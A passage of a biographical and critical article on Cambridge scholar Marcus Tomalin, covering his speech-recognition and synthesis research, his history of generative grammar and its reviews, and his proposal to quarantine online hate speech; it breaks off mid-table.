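# Marcus Tomalin: career and work in linguistics, speech technology and the ethics of language AI

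## Cambridge posts and research on speech technology

Marcus Tomalin is a scholar at the University of Cambridge who works on speech technology, the history of linguistics and the ethics of computer systems that use language. He wrote a history of generative grammar, the approach associated with Noam Chomsky in which a finite set of explicit rules should produce all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. He has since argued that platforms should hold back suspected hate speech until its recipient decides whether to see it. He has also argued that engineers who want to remove gender bias from translation software should train the finished system further on a small, chosen data set rather than change the original training data.

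Tomalin studied at Cambridge and at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia, according to *Dr Marcus Tomalin*, a profile from about 2019 by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He has belonged to the Machine Intelligence Laboratory, part of the Department of Engineering, since 1998, and later began working on AI ethics. In *Linguistics and the Formal Sciences* (2006), he dates his first tentative work on the book's historical topics to November 1995. He did both historical and technical research for a decade, and in the book's acknowledgments he thanks Phil Woodland, the Cambridge speech engineer who co-wrote many of his technical papers, "for offering me so many opportunities".

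Tomalin was a Fellow of Downing College in 2006. From 2007 he was also Downing's Director of Studies for Philosophy, overseeing its students in the subject, and a profile from about 2019 still lists him in that post. A later, undated profile by CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, lists him as a Fellow at Trinity Hall and manager of Giving Voice to Digital Democracies, a project on the social effects of AI systems that use language. It also lists him as a Director of Studies for Philosophy, without naming the college. Trinity Hall's page *Dr Neil Dewar* lists Dewar in the equivalent post there, so Tomalin's directorship probably did not move with his fellowship. Tomalin also teaches ethics to students of philosophy, computer science and information engineering.

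The subject of his publications changed after 2017. A computer-science bibliography headed *Marcus Tomalin* lists 25 papers between 2005 and 2024, and none from 2025 or 2026. Nearly all the papers up to 2017 are on engineering, apart from one on the history of Chomsky's early work. All six from 2020 onwards deal with hate speech, bias, hateful memes, online friction or empathy in dialogue systems. His interest in such topics is a little older. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Marcus Tomalin'* includes an opinion piece on translation and social justice that he wrote in June 2016, more than two years before the project began, while his stated affiliation was still the Department of Engineering.

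### How a speech recogniser of the 2000s worked

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words by computer. In the 2000s engineers built a recogniser from two statistical models. The acoustic model estimated how probable a stretch of sound was if the speaker had said a given sequence of words. The language model assigned a probability to the words themselves, whatever the recording sounded like. For a recording O, the program searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of

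p(O | W) × P(W)

where the first term came from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot choose between them. The language model can, because one of the two phrases is far more common in print.

Diehl, Gales, Tomalin and Woodland (2009) describe a typical Cambridge system in *Morphological Analysis and Decomposition for Arabic Speech-to-Text Systems*. The system reduced each short slice of sound to 39 numbers. Its acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats each speech sound as a chain of states that cannot be observed directly. The model had about 9,000 distinct states, each with its own statistical description of the 39 numbers, built from an average of 36 overlapping bell curves. The team trained the model on 1,538 hours of audio.

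The language model was an N-gram model, which predicts each word from the N−1 words before it, so a 4-gram model uses the previous three words. The development version learned its probabilities from 522 million words of news, broadcast and web text. A full search with the 4-gram model would have been slow, so the program made a quick first pass, kept a network of plausible alternatives called a lattice, and rescored those with the 4-gram model.

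Engineers scored the result by word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said.

### Finding the ends of sentences

A recogniser of this kind produced a string of words with no full stops, which was awkward for programs that parse or summarise text. *Using Conditional Random Fields for Sentence Boundary Detection in Speech*, a paper on a competing method, points out that such programs expect sentences.

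*SU Detection for RT-03f at Cambridge University* (Tomalin, Tranter and Woodland, 2003) addressed the problem in telephone conversations. The system again combined a model of sound with a model of words. The sound model took ten measurements at the end of each word, including the length of any pause and the pitch and loudness on either side, and used a decision tree to estimate the probability of a boundary. The word model was a language model trained on transcripts in which boundary marks counted as words, so it could learn, for instance, that a boundary often follows "okay". A decoder combined the two scores and chose the most probable label after each word: statement, question, unfinished sentence, brief acknowledgement such as "yeah", or no boundary.

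The error rate here is the number of missed and false boundaries divided by the number of real ones. A simple rule-based system of December 2002 had an error rate of 77.3%. By October 2003 the Cambridge system had reached 45.9% on the same test set, missing about 32% of the real boundaries and adding false ones equal to another 14% of the real total. When the team gave it an accurate human transcript instead of the recogniser's output, the error rate fell to 34.9%. Wrongly recognised words therefore accounted for around eleven points, and the difficulty of the task itself accounted for the rest.

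In *Recent Improvements in the CUED CTS SU System*, Tomalin and Woodland (2005) examined about 200 missed boundaries by hand. Some 41% fell where a speaker had started a new clause without a conjunction, as in "they destroyed all the national monuments he destroyed a large area". A reader sees the break at once because the first clause is grammatically complete, but a model that uses only the previous two or three words does not represent complete clauses. Tomalin and Woodland planned to run a parser over the output to find such places. This plan shows Tomalin's interest in syntax more plainly than anything else in his engineering work.

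The same slides describe a replacement for the decision tree. It used Gaussian mixture models, the same overlapping bell curves as in the acoustic model, with one set for each type of boundary. At first the only measurement was the pause. Used alone, the tree had an error of 115.3% and the best mixture 118.4%, both worse than the 100% for a program that never marked a boundary. The language model alone had an error of 63.4%, which fell to 58.0% when combined with the tree and 57.5% with the best mixture. The mixture's half-point advantage over the tree is small and comes from one test set, and a mixture with fewer components did worse than the tree.

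In *Discriminatively Trained Gaussian Mixture Models for Sentence Boundary Detection*, Tomalin and Woodland (2006) developed the idea further by using discriminative training, which adjusts the models to tell the boundary types apart, whereas ordinary training fits each type separately. Elsewhere, conditional random fields, which score a whole sequence of labels together, soon gave lower error rates than the usual hidden Markov systems.

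### Splitting Arabic words

Tomalin's bibliography lists eight papers from 2007 to 2012 with "Arabic" in the title. Arabic was difficult for speech recognisers because short words such as "and", "to" and "the" are written as part of the word that follows. A single noun therefore has many written forms, and a recogniser cannot output a form that is missing from its vocabulary. Diehl and colleagues cite earlier work in which 64,000-word dictionaries missed 0.5% of running words in English and 5% in Arabic.

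They addressed this by splitting the words before training. MADA, an existing set of software tools, separated five common prefixes from their stems. The phrase "and to the people", which Arabic writes as the single word *wllshʿb*, became the three units *w+ l+ Alshʿb*. MADA also restored the article to its standard spelling, *Al*, which the original word does not contain, so rejoining the pieces would give the wrong word. This kind of normalisation affected about a fifth of all units.

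The team treated the repair as translation, with split Arabic as the source language and ordinary Arabic as the target. They paired each written word with its pieces and trained a 3-gram model on sequences of these pairs, so that the choice of spelling depended on the neighbouring words. A lookup table could have done most of this, since context reduced the word error rate by at most 0.2 points.

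Splitting words also reduces the context a language model can use. If a three-word phrase becomes five units, a model limited to a fixed number of units covers less of the sentence. With a 3-gram model, the split system was slightly worse than the whole-word system on one of the three test sets, and it was consistently better only with 4-grams. Also splitting off the article in most positions made the results worse.

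The final systems had these word error rates on three test sets, each of about 20,000 words of broadcast news and conversation:

| System (Diehl and colleagues) | dev07 | eval07 | dev08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, spelled by letter | 13.1% | 14.4% | 15.2% |
| Split words, spelled by letter | 12.5% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Whole words, with short vowels | 11.6% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| First and third combined | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
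| Second and third combined | 11.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |

Splitting words improved results on every set by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the best combination beat its whole-word counterpart by a statistically significant margin. But a whole-word system that modelled the short vowels, which Arabic script normally leaves out, did as well or better without any splitting. Diehl, Gales and colleagues (2012) published a journal article on the same approach, *Morphological decomposition in Arabic ASR systems*.

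### Where to put an "uh"

Tomalin also worked on speech synthesis, which converts text to speech. Synthetic voices of the early 2010s did not hesitate as people do, because the texts they read aloud contained no hesitations. Linguists call "um" and "uh" filled pauses, and psychologists have found that they can help a listener recall words or react faster. In *Investigating Automatic & Human Filled Pause Insertion for Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Tomalin and colleagues (2014) asked whether a program could learn where to put them. Their co-authors were Mirjam Wester and Simon King of Edinburgh and William Byrne of Cambridge. Byrne later had a role in the digital democracies project too.

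The researchers first checked whether hesitations follow a pattern that could be learned. Seventy-two Edinburgh students each read half of a set of 60 sentences, taken from meetings and newspaper text, and marked where they would hesitate if they were speaking. The most popular position in a sentence received 26% of insertions, compared with 10% expected by chance, and the top three received 56%, compared with 29%. In almost 97% of the meeting sentences, the original speaker had hesitated in at least one of the students' three most popular positions.

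Part of one of those sentences, "and it's maybe printed on to the circuit board", illustrates the program's method. Its nine words leave ten possible places for an "uh", including the beginning and the end. The program has to find the most probable of eleven versions, ten with an "uh" and one without.

The program scores each candidate with two language models, a 4-gram model and a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of everything earlier in the sentence. For each word, it takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. It then multiplies the averages along the whole sentence and keeps the candidate with the highest product. Suppose, with invented figures and equal weights, that the 4-gram model gives "uh" a probability of 0.04 after "and" and the network gives it 0.06, for an average of 0.05. After "the circuit", the two figures might be 0.0001 and 0.0003,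 for an average of 0.0002, which makes "uh" 250 times less likely there. Inserting "uh" after "circuit" also lowers the probability of the next word, because "board" very often follows "circuit" and hardly ever follows "circuit uh".

Dall and colleagues trained the models on 19.5 million words of transcribed conversation and tested them on 2,000 sentences, half of which contained three pauses each. They reported precision (the share of a system's choices that were right), recall (the share of the right answers it found) and the F-score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect system. On the test set, random insertion had an F-score of 0.15, the 4-gram model 0.24, the network 0.40, and the two models combined 0.48. About 1,000 sentences needed a pause. The 4-gram model proposed too few pauses (359) and the network too many (1,877), while the combination proposed 1,217.

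The authors suggest that this performance rivals the students' 56% agreement on their top three positions. They call the comparison cautious, and caution is warranted because the students' figure measures how far people agree with each other, while the program's measures how often it matches a transcript.

In a listening test, people preferred an "uh" in the students' favourite position to one in a position nobody had chosen, by 61% to 29%. But they overwhelmingly judged the same sentence more natural with no "uh" at all. An earlier study by other researchers had found the opposite, but its listeners knew that they were judging pauses in a dialogue system. Dall and colleagues also blamed their own synthetic "uh", which came from a voice trained on someone reading aloud. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

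The group went on to study both the placement and the sound of the pauses, according to the abstracts in the Centre for Speech Technology Research's *Publications by Rasmus Dall*. In 2015 Tomalin led a paper that moved the placement method into a lattice, and the combined models again performed better than either one alone. Another paper that year examined whether fillers such as "um" and "you know" change the personality that listeners attribute to a voice. In 2016 Dall, Tomalin and Wester studied the sound of the pauses. They got the best overall quality by training one voice on read and spontaneous speech, labelling each recording by type, and using the spontaneous label only for the pauses.

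All these methods are now outdated. Large neural networks that learn to map sound directly to text have replaced the separate acoustic and language models, and many of them also produce punctuation. Neural synthesisers trained on spontaneous recordings can place an "uh" without a separate program to choose its position.

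## The origins of generative grammar and other work on the history of language study

While Tomalin was building language models for speech recognisers, he was also writing about Chomsky, who had rejected such models as a theory of grammar in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). In *Linguistics and the Formal Sciences*, Tomalin traces Chomsky's alternative, generative grammar, to the formal sciences of mathematics and logic, which work with symbols and rules of derivation rather than observation. He links early generative grammar in particular to Formalism and Logicism, two programmes that mathematicians and philosophers devised to give mathematics secure foundations.

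### From the foundations of mathematics to Chomsky

By 1900 many mathematicians hoped to base arithmetic and calculus on set theory, but they then found contradictions in it. The best known concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Any theorem that rested on the theory was therefore open to doubt.

Bertrand Russell's version of logicism treats mathematics as a branch of logic. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to define numbers in logical terms and derive arithmetic from logical axioms. Formalism was David Hilbert's programme. He wanted to write all of mathematics in a single formal language, with axioms and rules that apply to strings of symbols regardless of their meaning, and then to prove that the rules could never produce a contradiction.

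Tomalin first connects these programmes to linguistics through Leonard Bloomfield, the leading American linguist of the 1930s, who published "A Set of Postulates for the Science of Language" in 1926. Bloomfield defines an utterance as an act of speech, assumes that within certain communities successive utterances are alike or partly alike, and continues in numbered steps. Tomalin sees the article as a sign that linguists were taking up the axiomatic-deductive method, which derives everything else from a few stated assumptions. He also thinks Formalism may have encouraged Bloomfield's scepticism about the role of meaning in linguistics.

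The next link is philosophical. Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine published "Steps Towards a Constructive Nominalism" in 1947. Nominalists of their kind deny that abstract objects such as sets exist, so the two tried to describe formal languages by referring only to concrete things such as marks on paper. Goodman taught Chomsky philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, and Chomsky later sat in on Quine's logic course at Harvard. Tomalin calls one strand of Chomsky's early work "constructive nominalist syntax". In *Concerning the Roots of Transformational Generative Grammar*, a long review of the book, Seuren (2009) complains that Tomalin never defines the phrase.

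Chomsky's own writings support this part of the argument more firmly. In the December 1951 revision of his master's thesis, on modern Hebrew, he asked for the "most efficient, economical, and elegant device" that would generate a given body of sentences. Goodman had been working on how to measure the simplicity of a theory's basic concepts. Chomsky published a 1953 article on syntactic analysis in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and in 1955 he titled a long manuscript "The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory".

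Between 1955 and 1957 Chomsky also changed his view of what a linguistic theory should provide. He gave up looking for a discovery procedure, a mechanical method for extracting a grammar from recorded speech, and settled for an evaluation procedure, which chooses between grammars that linguists have already proposed. The grammars now used transformations, rules that turn one sentence structure into another, such as an active sentence into a passive one. Tomalin relates these to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "transformation rules", the rules for drawing inferences in *The Logical Syntax of Language*.

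### What a recursive rule does

Among the techniques that Tomalin follows from mathematics into syntax is recursive definition. The natural numbers are the standard example: 1 is a natural number, and if *n* is a natural number then so is *n* + 1. These two clauses define an infinite set. A grammar can do the same for strings of words, or of letters:

S → aSb
S → ab

The arrow means "rewrite as". To derive aabb:

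1. Start with S.
2. Apply the first rule, which gives aSb.
3. Apply the second rule to the S in the middle, which gives aabb.

No S is left, so the derivation ends. Using the first rule twice before the second gives aaabbb. The grammar generates every string of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's. The first rule is recursive because the symbol on its left side also appears on its right. Without this rule, the grammar would generate only the string ab.

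A 4-gram model of the kind used in the Cambridge recognisers cannot do this, because after three b's it has no record of how many a's came before. A model with a longer memory fails in the same way on longer strings. Chomsky thought the point mattered for real languages because English has pairs such as "if" and "then" that can enclose other such pairs, but *Syntactic Structures* contains no proof that English as a whole is beyond models of this kind. He also had a practical reason for wanting recursive rules. Arsenijević and Hinzen quote his 1956 remark that a grammar without them would be "prohibitively complex".

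### Seuren's review and the case of Emil Post

Pieter Seuren, a linguist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, praised Tomalin's courage and his attention to little-known writings by Bloomfield and Chomsky. But he thought the book grossly inflated the importance of logic and mathematics, and wrote that it gave them at least two thirds of its length. According to the table of contents, the two chapters on the formal sciences fill less than half of the main text, 87 of 200 pages, and 18 of those are about formal theories of language. Seuren may also have been counting the logical material in the chapters on Chomsky. He also raised more serious objections to particular points.

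One of them concerns the mathematician Emil Post (1897–1954). Post developed what he called production systems between 1919 and 1921, as Pullum (2025) recounts in *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post*. His purpose was to turn the reasoning in *Principia Mathematica* into operations on strings. A production states that if strings of certain shapes are already on a list, one may add another string to it. The rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" becomes

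(P₁ ⊃ P₂), P₁ ⇒ P₂

where P₁ and P₂ stand for any strings whatever. A person applying it does not need to know that ⊃ means "implies". In a paper of 1947 Post used a simpler type of production, which replaces one fixed string with another wherever it occurs. The first rule of the toy grammar fits this pattern exactly:

P₁ S P₂ ⇒ P₁ aSb P₂

The toy grammar is therefore a Post system. Chomsky acknowledged at a congress in 1960 that a rewriting rule is "a special case of a production in the sense ...".

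Seuren accused Tomalin of missing this connection. That is too strong, since the book describes Post's theory in its section on recursive definitions and later calls it "a useful framework" that syntacticians could adapt. But that phrase understates the importance of Post's formalism. In Pullum's judgement, Chomsky's grammars from 1955 to about 1964 simply restate it less rigorously. *Tracking the origins of transformational generative grammar* (Scholz and Pullum 2007), an earlier review of the book, had already drawn attention to Post's papers and to Chomsky's reluctance to cite them.

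In 1943 Post published a proof that any set of strings a production system can generate can also be generated by a much simpler system, provided that the derivation may use some extra symbols. Each rule in the simpler system only removes a fixed string from the front and adds another at the end. Chomsky's transformations could do at least that much, so they could generate any set of sentences that has a finite grammar at all. A theory that permissive rules out almost nothing as a possible human language. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this complaint in 1961, and several mathematical linguists proved versions of the result over the next dozen years. Pullum points out that Post's theorem had made the result very plausible from the start.

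Whether Chomsky took the idea from Post is harder to establish. The verb "generate", a technical term of Post's, appears in the December 1951 version of Chomsky's thesis but not in the version he submitted in June. According to second-hand testimony that Pullum gathered, a class Chomsky took at Pennsylvania used a 1950 textbook by the logician Paul Rosenbloom. Rosenbloom explained production systems at length and suggested that they might be useful in linguistics. Yet Chomsky cited the book only for the algebra of joining strings. He told the historian Liesbeth De Mol that he learned of Post systems from a book by Martin Davis, almost certainly one published in 1958.

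In *More Concerning the Roots of Transformational Generative Grammar*, Nevin sided with Seuren and called Post the "actual though largely unacknowledged inventor" of rewriting systems. Pullum agrees that Post invented them but thinks Nevin and Seuren overstate Chomsky's debt to Post's papers. He counts eight works in which Chomsky mentions Post, which suggests that Chomsky was not hiding a source. Pullum also believes that no other twentieth-century linguist cited Post, though he quotes a 1991 book in which Zellig Harris, Chomsky's teacher, mentions Post's techniques.

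Post's methods could spread without his name attached. In 1963 Arnold Zwicky wrote a paper on grammars that generate sets of numbers, a subject close to Post's, and did not mention him. Zwicky (2026), in *Intellectual history*, still calls the source of the paper's central idea a puzzle. Chomsky probably picked up the approach from his teachers and from Rosenbloom, and read Post's own work some years later.

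Seuren's objection is therefore right about emphasis, but on balance it supports Tomalin's thesis. Post started from the main work of Logicism and treated proof as the manipulation of symbols, much as the Formalists did. If Chomsky's early grammars are Post systems, their connection with the foundations of mathematics is closer than Tomalin claimed.

Seuren also regretted that the book does not discuss decidability. A set of strings is decidable if a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a given string belongs to it. For the toy grammar, the procedure only has to check the order of the letters and count them. If English were not decidable, no program could parse all of it without outside information. The question belonged in a book on grammar and logic, particularly one whose author planned to use a parser in his own speech research.

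### Bloomfield's postulates and the word "formal"

According to Seuren, Bloomfield's postulates were not a formal theory. A formal theory needs rules of derivation that depend only on the symbols and their arrangement, but Bloomfield wrote definitions and assumptions in ordinary English and supplied no such rules. Seuren traces the format to the psychologist Albert Weiss, who published a set of postulates for behaviourist psychology in 1925, and regards "axiomatic" as a fashionable label for a concise statement of principles.

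This objection succeeds. Tomalin could reply that a fashion for axioms is evidence of mathematical prestige, and that he claimed only that an influence on Bloomfield regarding meaning was "certainly possible". But prestige is a much weaker connection than the use of a method. Tomalin also reports that Bloomfield did not think his own mathematical work met academic standards.

The claim about meaning has another weakness, because Seuren thinks Tomalin conflates two senses of "formal". In logic, a system is formal if every derivation follows from the shapes and order of the symbols, so that a computer could carry it out. In linguistics, "formal" often describes the study of a language's forms rather than its meanings. A theory of meaning can be formal in the logician's sense. Richard Montague's semantics, for example, uses set theory to calculate the conditions under which a sentence is true.

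Seuren is right about the logic, but the confusion was already present in Tomalin's sources. Chomsky wrote in 1955 that a theory is formal if it deals with form as opposed to meaning. A historian has to report that usage, but should also point out the ambiguity, because it affects the argument. Hilbert set meaning aside so that he could check proofs mechanically, whereas Bloomfield excluded it because he did not think it could be observed. The superficial similarity between their positions is poor evidence that one influenced the other.

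### Harris, positivism and behaviourism

Seuren argues that the decisive steps came from within linguistics, in the work of Zellig Harris. At the end of *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951, with a preface dated January 1947), Harris wrote that linguistic analysis leads to statements with which anyone could "synthesize or predict utterances in the language". Chomsky read the book in proof in 1947. Seuren traces generative grammar to this passage, and Pullum agrees that it clearly anticipates the idea.

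Harris also used transformations. He wanted to classify the expressions in a text by where they occur, without relying on meaning. Suppose a text contains "Jim was fired by the boss" and "The boss fired the secretary". "Jim" and "the secretary" occur in different positions, so the analysis doesn't show what they have in common. If the analyst first turns the passive sentence into "The boss fired Jim", both expressions follow "fired" and belong in the same class. By 1955 Harris had moved from this technique to a grammar in which simple "kernel" sentences are the input to transformations. Seuren considers Harris's version and Chomsky's roughly identical by about 1957.

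Tomalin declined to discuss whether Harris or Chomsky came first, calling such investigations "undeniably entertaining" before turning to other influences. This omission is hard to defend in a book subtitled *The Origins of Generative Grammar*, and Seuren's criticism of it is his most damaging. The comparison with Carnap does not make up for the omission, because Carnap's rules derive one statement from another, while those of Harris and Chomsky relate the structures of sentences.

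Still, the evidence does not favour a purely linguistic origin. Harris described his statements as "a deductive system" with axioms and theorems, which are terms from logic, and he did not use "generate" in the technical sense until 1954, more than two years after Chomsky. Seuren concedes that Harris's reading in logic provided the initial inspiration, and that Tomalin amply demonstrates that transformations were present in the logical literature. Seuren's objections are also in some tension, because he wants more credit for Post, a logician, and more for linguistics as opposed to logic. Both objections can be right if Harris supplied the problem and logic supplied the notation, but the formal sciences would then still be essential.

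Seuren's remaining complaint is that the book never mentions the philosophical questions raised by positivism and the philosophy of science. Positivism limits knowledge to what people can observe, and behaviourism applies that limit to the mind by studying only behaviour. Seuren argues that these doctrines, far more than mathematics, explain why Bloomfield and Harris classified forms by their distribution, and that Chomsky's 1955 manuscript was itself strictly behaviourist.

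That overstates the omission. The book discusses Carnap, a leading positivist, and Tomalin's chapter in Kibbee's collection *Chomskyan (R)evolutions* (2010) refers readers to pages 198–200 of the book for views on whether linguistics is a science. Seuren also wanted more on Chomsky's conversion from behaviourism, which first appeared in a 1959 review, but Tomalin's detailed account stops in 1957. But no chapter or section heading in the book mentions behaviourism or positivism, and a full account of the origins of generative grammar would need to cover both.

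### Recursion reconsidered

Tomalin's later papers distinguish the meanings of "recursion", something Seuren had faulted him for not doing with "formal". In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the part of the language faculty unique to humans might consist only of recursion and its connections to other mental systems. In *Reconsidering Recursion in Syntactic Theory* (2007), Tomalin identified five possible meanings of "recursion" and found it impossible to tell which one Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch intended.

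In the toy grammar, "recursion" might refer to the definition of an infinite set in a few clauses, to a rule whose left-hand symbol appears again on the right, or to a structure that contains another of the same kind. If speakers of some language never put one clause inside another, this would count against the hypothesis on the last reading but not necessarily on the first. Tomalin thought the most general of his five senses was the most suitable. On that reading, the proposal is that the faculty contains a component for defining syntactic objects inductively, building complex ones from simpler ones. He recommended replacing "recursion" in linguistic theory with a more precise phrase such as "inductive definition". Pullum, whose criticism of the 2006 book became public in 2007, now avoids the word wherever he can and recommends Tomalin's discussion of its ambiguity.

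Tomalin (2011), in *Syntactic Structures and Recursive Devices*, traced the problem back to the 1950s, when the term was already ambiguous and Chomsky used "recursive devices" in *Syntactic Structures* without defining them. This qualifies the 2006 book's account of recursive definition as one of the techniques that linguists took from mathematics, since they also inherited an unsettled vocabulary. The argument was not a reply to Seuren's review, as Tomalin had presented a version of it at a conference in 2007, two years before the review appeared.

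### Ideas that move between theories

The chapter in Kibbee's volume, "Migrating propositions and the evolution of Generative Grammar", does not mention Seuren's review either, although Seuren co-wrote another chapter in the same collection. It does discuss the philosophy of science that Seuren had found missing. Tomalin borrows the idea of a research programme, which has a core that its members protect and auxiliary propositions that they are willing to change. He then asks how a proposition can pass from one programme to a rival.

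His main example comes from Relational Grammar, a theory that David Perlmutter and Paul Postal developed in the 1970s. Chomsky defined "subject" and "object" by their positions in a tree diagram of the sentence. Perlmutter and Postal treated them as basic notions that need no definition. This helped them see that verbs without an object fall into two classes, a claim they called the Unaccusative Hypothesis. In the Italian *Giovanni telefona* ("Giovanni telephones"), Giovanni is the subject at every level of analysis. In *Giovanni arriva* ("Giovanni arrives"), he starts as the object and becomes the subject.

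Postal had suggested something similar in a 1962 thesis written within generative grammar. The idea became precise in Relational Grammar, and Luigi Burzio then brought it back into Chomsky's framework in the 1980s, where Giovanni moves from object to subject position in the tree. Tomalin calls this a circular migration and thinks historians and philosophers of science have neglected the pattern. He suggests that Relational Grammar could make the idea more precise because it left out much of the detail that generative grammarians had to analyse, such as the internal structure of noun phrases.

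The evidence for borrowing is good here, since Burzio credited Perlmutter explicitly. It is weaker for Tomalin's second example, a principle that links the meaning of a clause to its initial grammatical relations. Mark Baker proposed a version in 1988 and acknowledged an "important conceptual similarity" to the relational one, which is not the same as saying he borrowed it. Tomalin presents the chapter as a preliminary study, and two examples from one pair of theories cannot show how common such migrations are. The chapter also starts in 1965, so it does not fill the gaps that Seuren found in the account of the 1950s.

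Tomalin's other books are on subjects further from syntactic theory. One is about the essayist William Hazlitt, and another is about missionary linguistics on the Pacific Northwest Coast. He has also written on the French language in British literature and on telling the time.

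## The digital democracies project and the proposal to quarantine hate speech

Giving Voice to Digital Democracies began at CRASSH in October 2018, with funding from the Humanities and Social Change International Foundation. Tomalin managed the project, and Ian Roberts, a professor of linguistics, was the principal investigator. The co-investigators were Bill Byrne, who had worked with Tomalin on hesitations in synthetic speech, and the computational linguist Ann Copestake. Stefanie Ullmann, a linguist, and Shauna Concannon held the two postdoctoral posts. Byrne told CRASSH that he looked forward to hearing from lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, whose views engineers seldom encounter. CRASSH gives no end date for the project, but it still describes Tomalin and Ullmann as members in an interview about a book dated 2024.

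The team set out to write design objectives for more ethical and trustworthy language systems. CRASSH's *Giving Voice to Digital Democracies* illustrates the problem with a voter who asks Siri which party to choose. Siri might compare the manifestos with the voter's values, or it might name the party that offers its manufacturer the best tax breaks, and the voter could not tell which. The project's research questions covered the ethics of such systems, the removal of social bias, the spread of false information and the possible benefits of better systems. The question about bias led to a study of gender in machine translation.

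Speakers at the project's first public workshop, on 25 March 2019, included Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Margaret Mitchell of Google and Baroness Grender of the House of Lords committee on AI. According to the programme in CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tomalin spoke on the ethics of language and algorithmic decision-making. He has made no known public statement on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

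### Holding a post before anyone reads it

In 2019 the large platforms dealt with most hate speech only after a complaint. On Facebook, a user had to read a message, find it offensive and report it. One of about 15,000 moderators then decided under the company's rules whether to remove it. In *Quarantining online hate speech*, which appeared in print in 2020, Ullmann and Tomalin (2019) call such methods "Too Little Too Late", because the harm comes before the decision. The moderators also have to read hundreds of disturbing posts. Ullmann and Tomalin adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that an action's effect on people matters at least as much as how the agent decided on it. By that standard, a complaints procedure fails even if the moderators apply the rules perfectly.

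Ullmann and Tomalin propose to treat hate speech as email systems treat malicious software. Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection, for instance, gives each email a score, moves those above a threshold to a separate area and deletes them after 15 days. A quarantine for hate speech would work as follows:

1. The sender submits a post.
2. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, estimates whether the post is hate speech.
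3. If the estimate is low, the post appears as usual.
4. If it is high, the platform holds the post and alerts the recipient.
5. The recipient decides whether to read the post and whether to let it appear.

The alert gives the sender's name, the suspected type of hate speech and a severity reading from 0 to 1 on a dial called the Hate O'Meter. The paper's example is a homophobic comment under a YouTube video by the skier Gus Kenworthy. He would have seen the username and the warning, and could have deleted the comment without reading it. In the magazine Cambridge Catalyst, Tomalin added a warning for the sender, which supplied his title: *Are you sure you want to post it?*

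A list of banned words would not be enough for step 2. Ullmann and Tomalin quote a tweet in which the comedian Kevin Hart says that if his son played with a doll's house, he would break it over the boy's head and tell him "that's gay". "Gay" is not a slur in itself, so a program has to interpret the whole sentence.

The best argument for quarantining is that its mistakes can be easy to undo. A moderator who wrongly deletes a post silences the sender, whereas a recipient can release a wrongly held post with one tap. Recipients also know things that no moderator knows, such as whether the sender is an old friend making a joke. People who receive a great deal of abuse would gain most. In the University of Cambridge press release *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers* (2019), Tomalin said that anonymous hate speech was deterring women and people from minority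 groups from public life.

### Who has to consent

Many posts are read by people other than the person they address. Ullmann and Tomalin describe three ways of handling such posts, and test the methods on a case in which one neo-Nazi writes an antisemitic post on another's public feed and both agree to let it appear.

| Method | Who receives an alert | Result when both neo-Nazis consent |
|---|---|---|
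| Bipartite | The sender and the direct recipient | Everyone can read the post |
| Multipartite | The sender, the direct recipient and every later reader | Each later reader sees a warning and must agree before reading |
| Elective | Anyone who has asked for protection from that type of hate speech | Readers who chose protection see a warning, and the rest see the post |

The Bipartite Method fails here, since the two people whose consent it requires are the two who want the post to spread. The other methods protect people who come across the post by chance, but the neo-Nazis can still address anyone willing to click. That may not satisfy the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom the paper cites. He argues that hate speech damages the public assurance that members of the targeted group can live as equals, and a reader's consent does not restore that assurance.

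The Bipartite Method is also open to a free-speech objection. A flagged post appears only if the recipient agrees, which contradicts Tomalin's statement in the press release that the system "doesn't stop people posting or viewing what they like". If a constituent leaves an angry comment on a politician's page and the classifier wrongly flags it, the politician can keep everyone else from seeing it. Page owners on many platforms can already delete comments, but a hate-speech label would give them a respectable reason to do so. The remedy is to let recipients refuse to read a post without also deciding whether other people can see it.

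The Elective Method comes closest to this and is the most defensible of the three. Parents could also set it for a child's account, with a password to release a held post. Its weak point is the default setting, because if protection starts switched off, a new user will read the first abusive message before learning that the option exists.

Ullmann and Tomalin also defend the scheme with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between two kinds of liberty. They describe the sender's freedom to write as positive liberty and the recipient's freedom to choose what to receive as negative liberty. But for Berlin negative liberty is freedom from interference by others, which a sender who objects to censorship is also claiming. His distinction therefore does not settle whose claim should prevail.

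### Certainty, severity and false alarms

A more basic fault of the Hate O'Meter is that it treats the classifier's confidence as a measure of harm. Ullmann and Tomalin say that its reading can "easily be generated" from the confidence score, with 0 for a harmless post and 1 for an extremely harmful one. But a confidence score estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category. A crude but minor insult might score 0.98 because it resembles thousands of labelled examples, while a veiled death threat might score 0.55 because its wording is unusual. The dial would then show the insult as worse. To measure severity, engineers would have to train the system on posts that people had graded for harm, which is harder because annotators already disagree about what counts as hate speech.

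Even as a measure of certainty, the score can mislead when hate speech is rare. Take an invented sample of 10,000 posts of which 1% are hateful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

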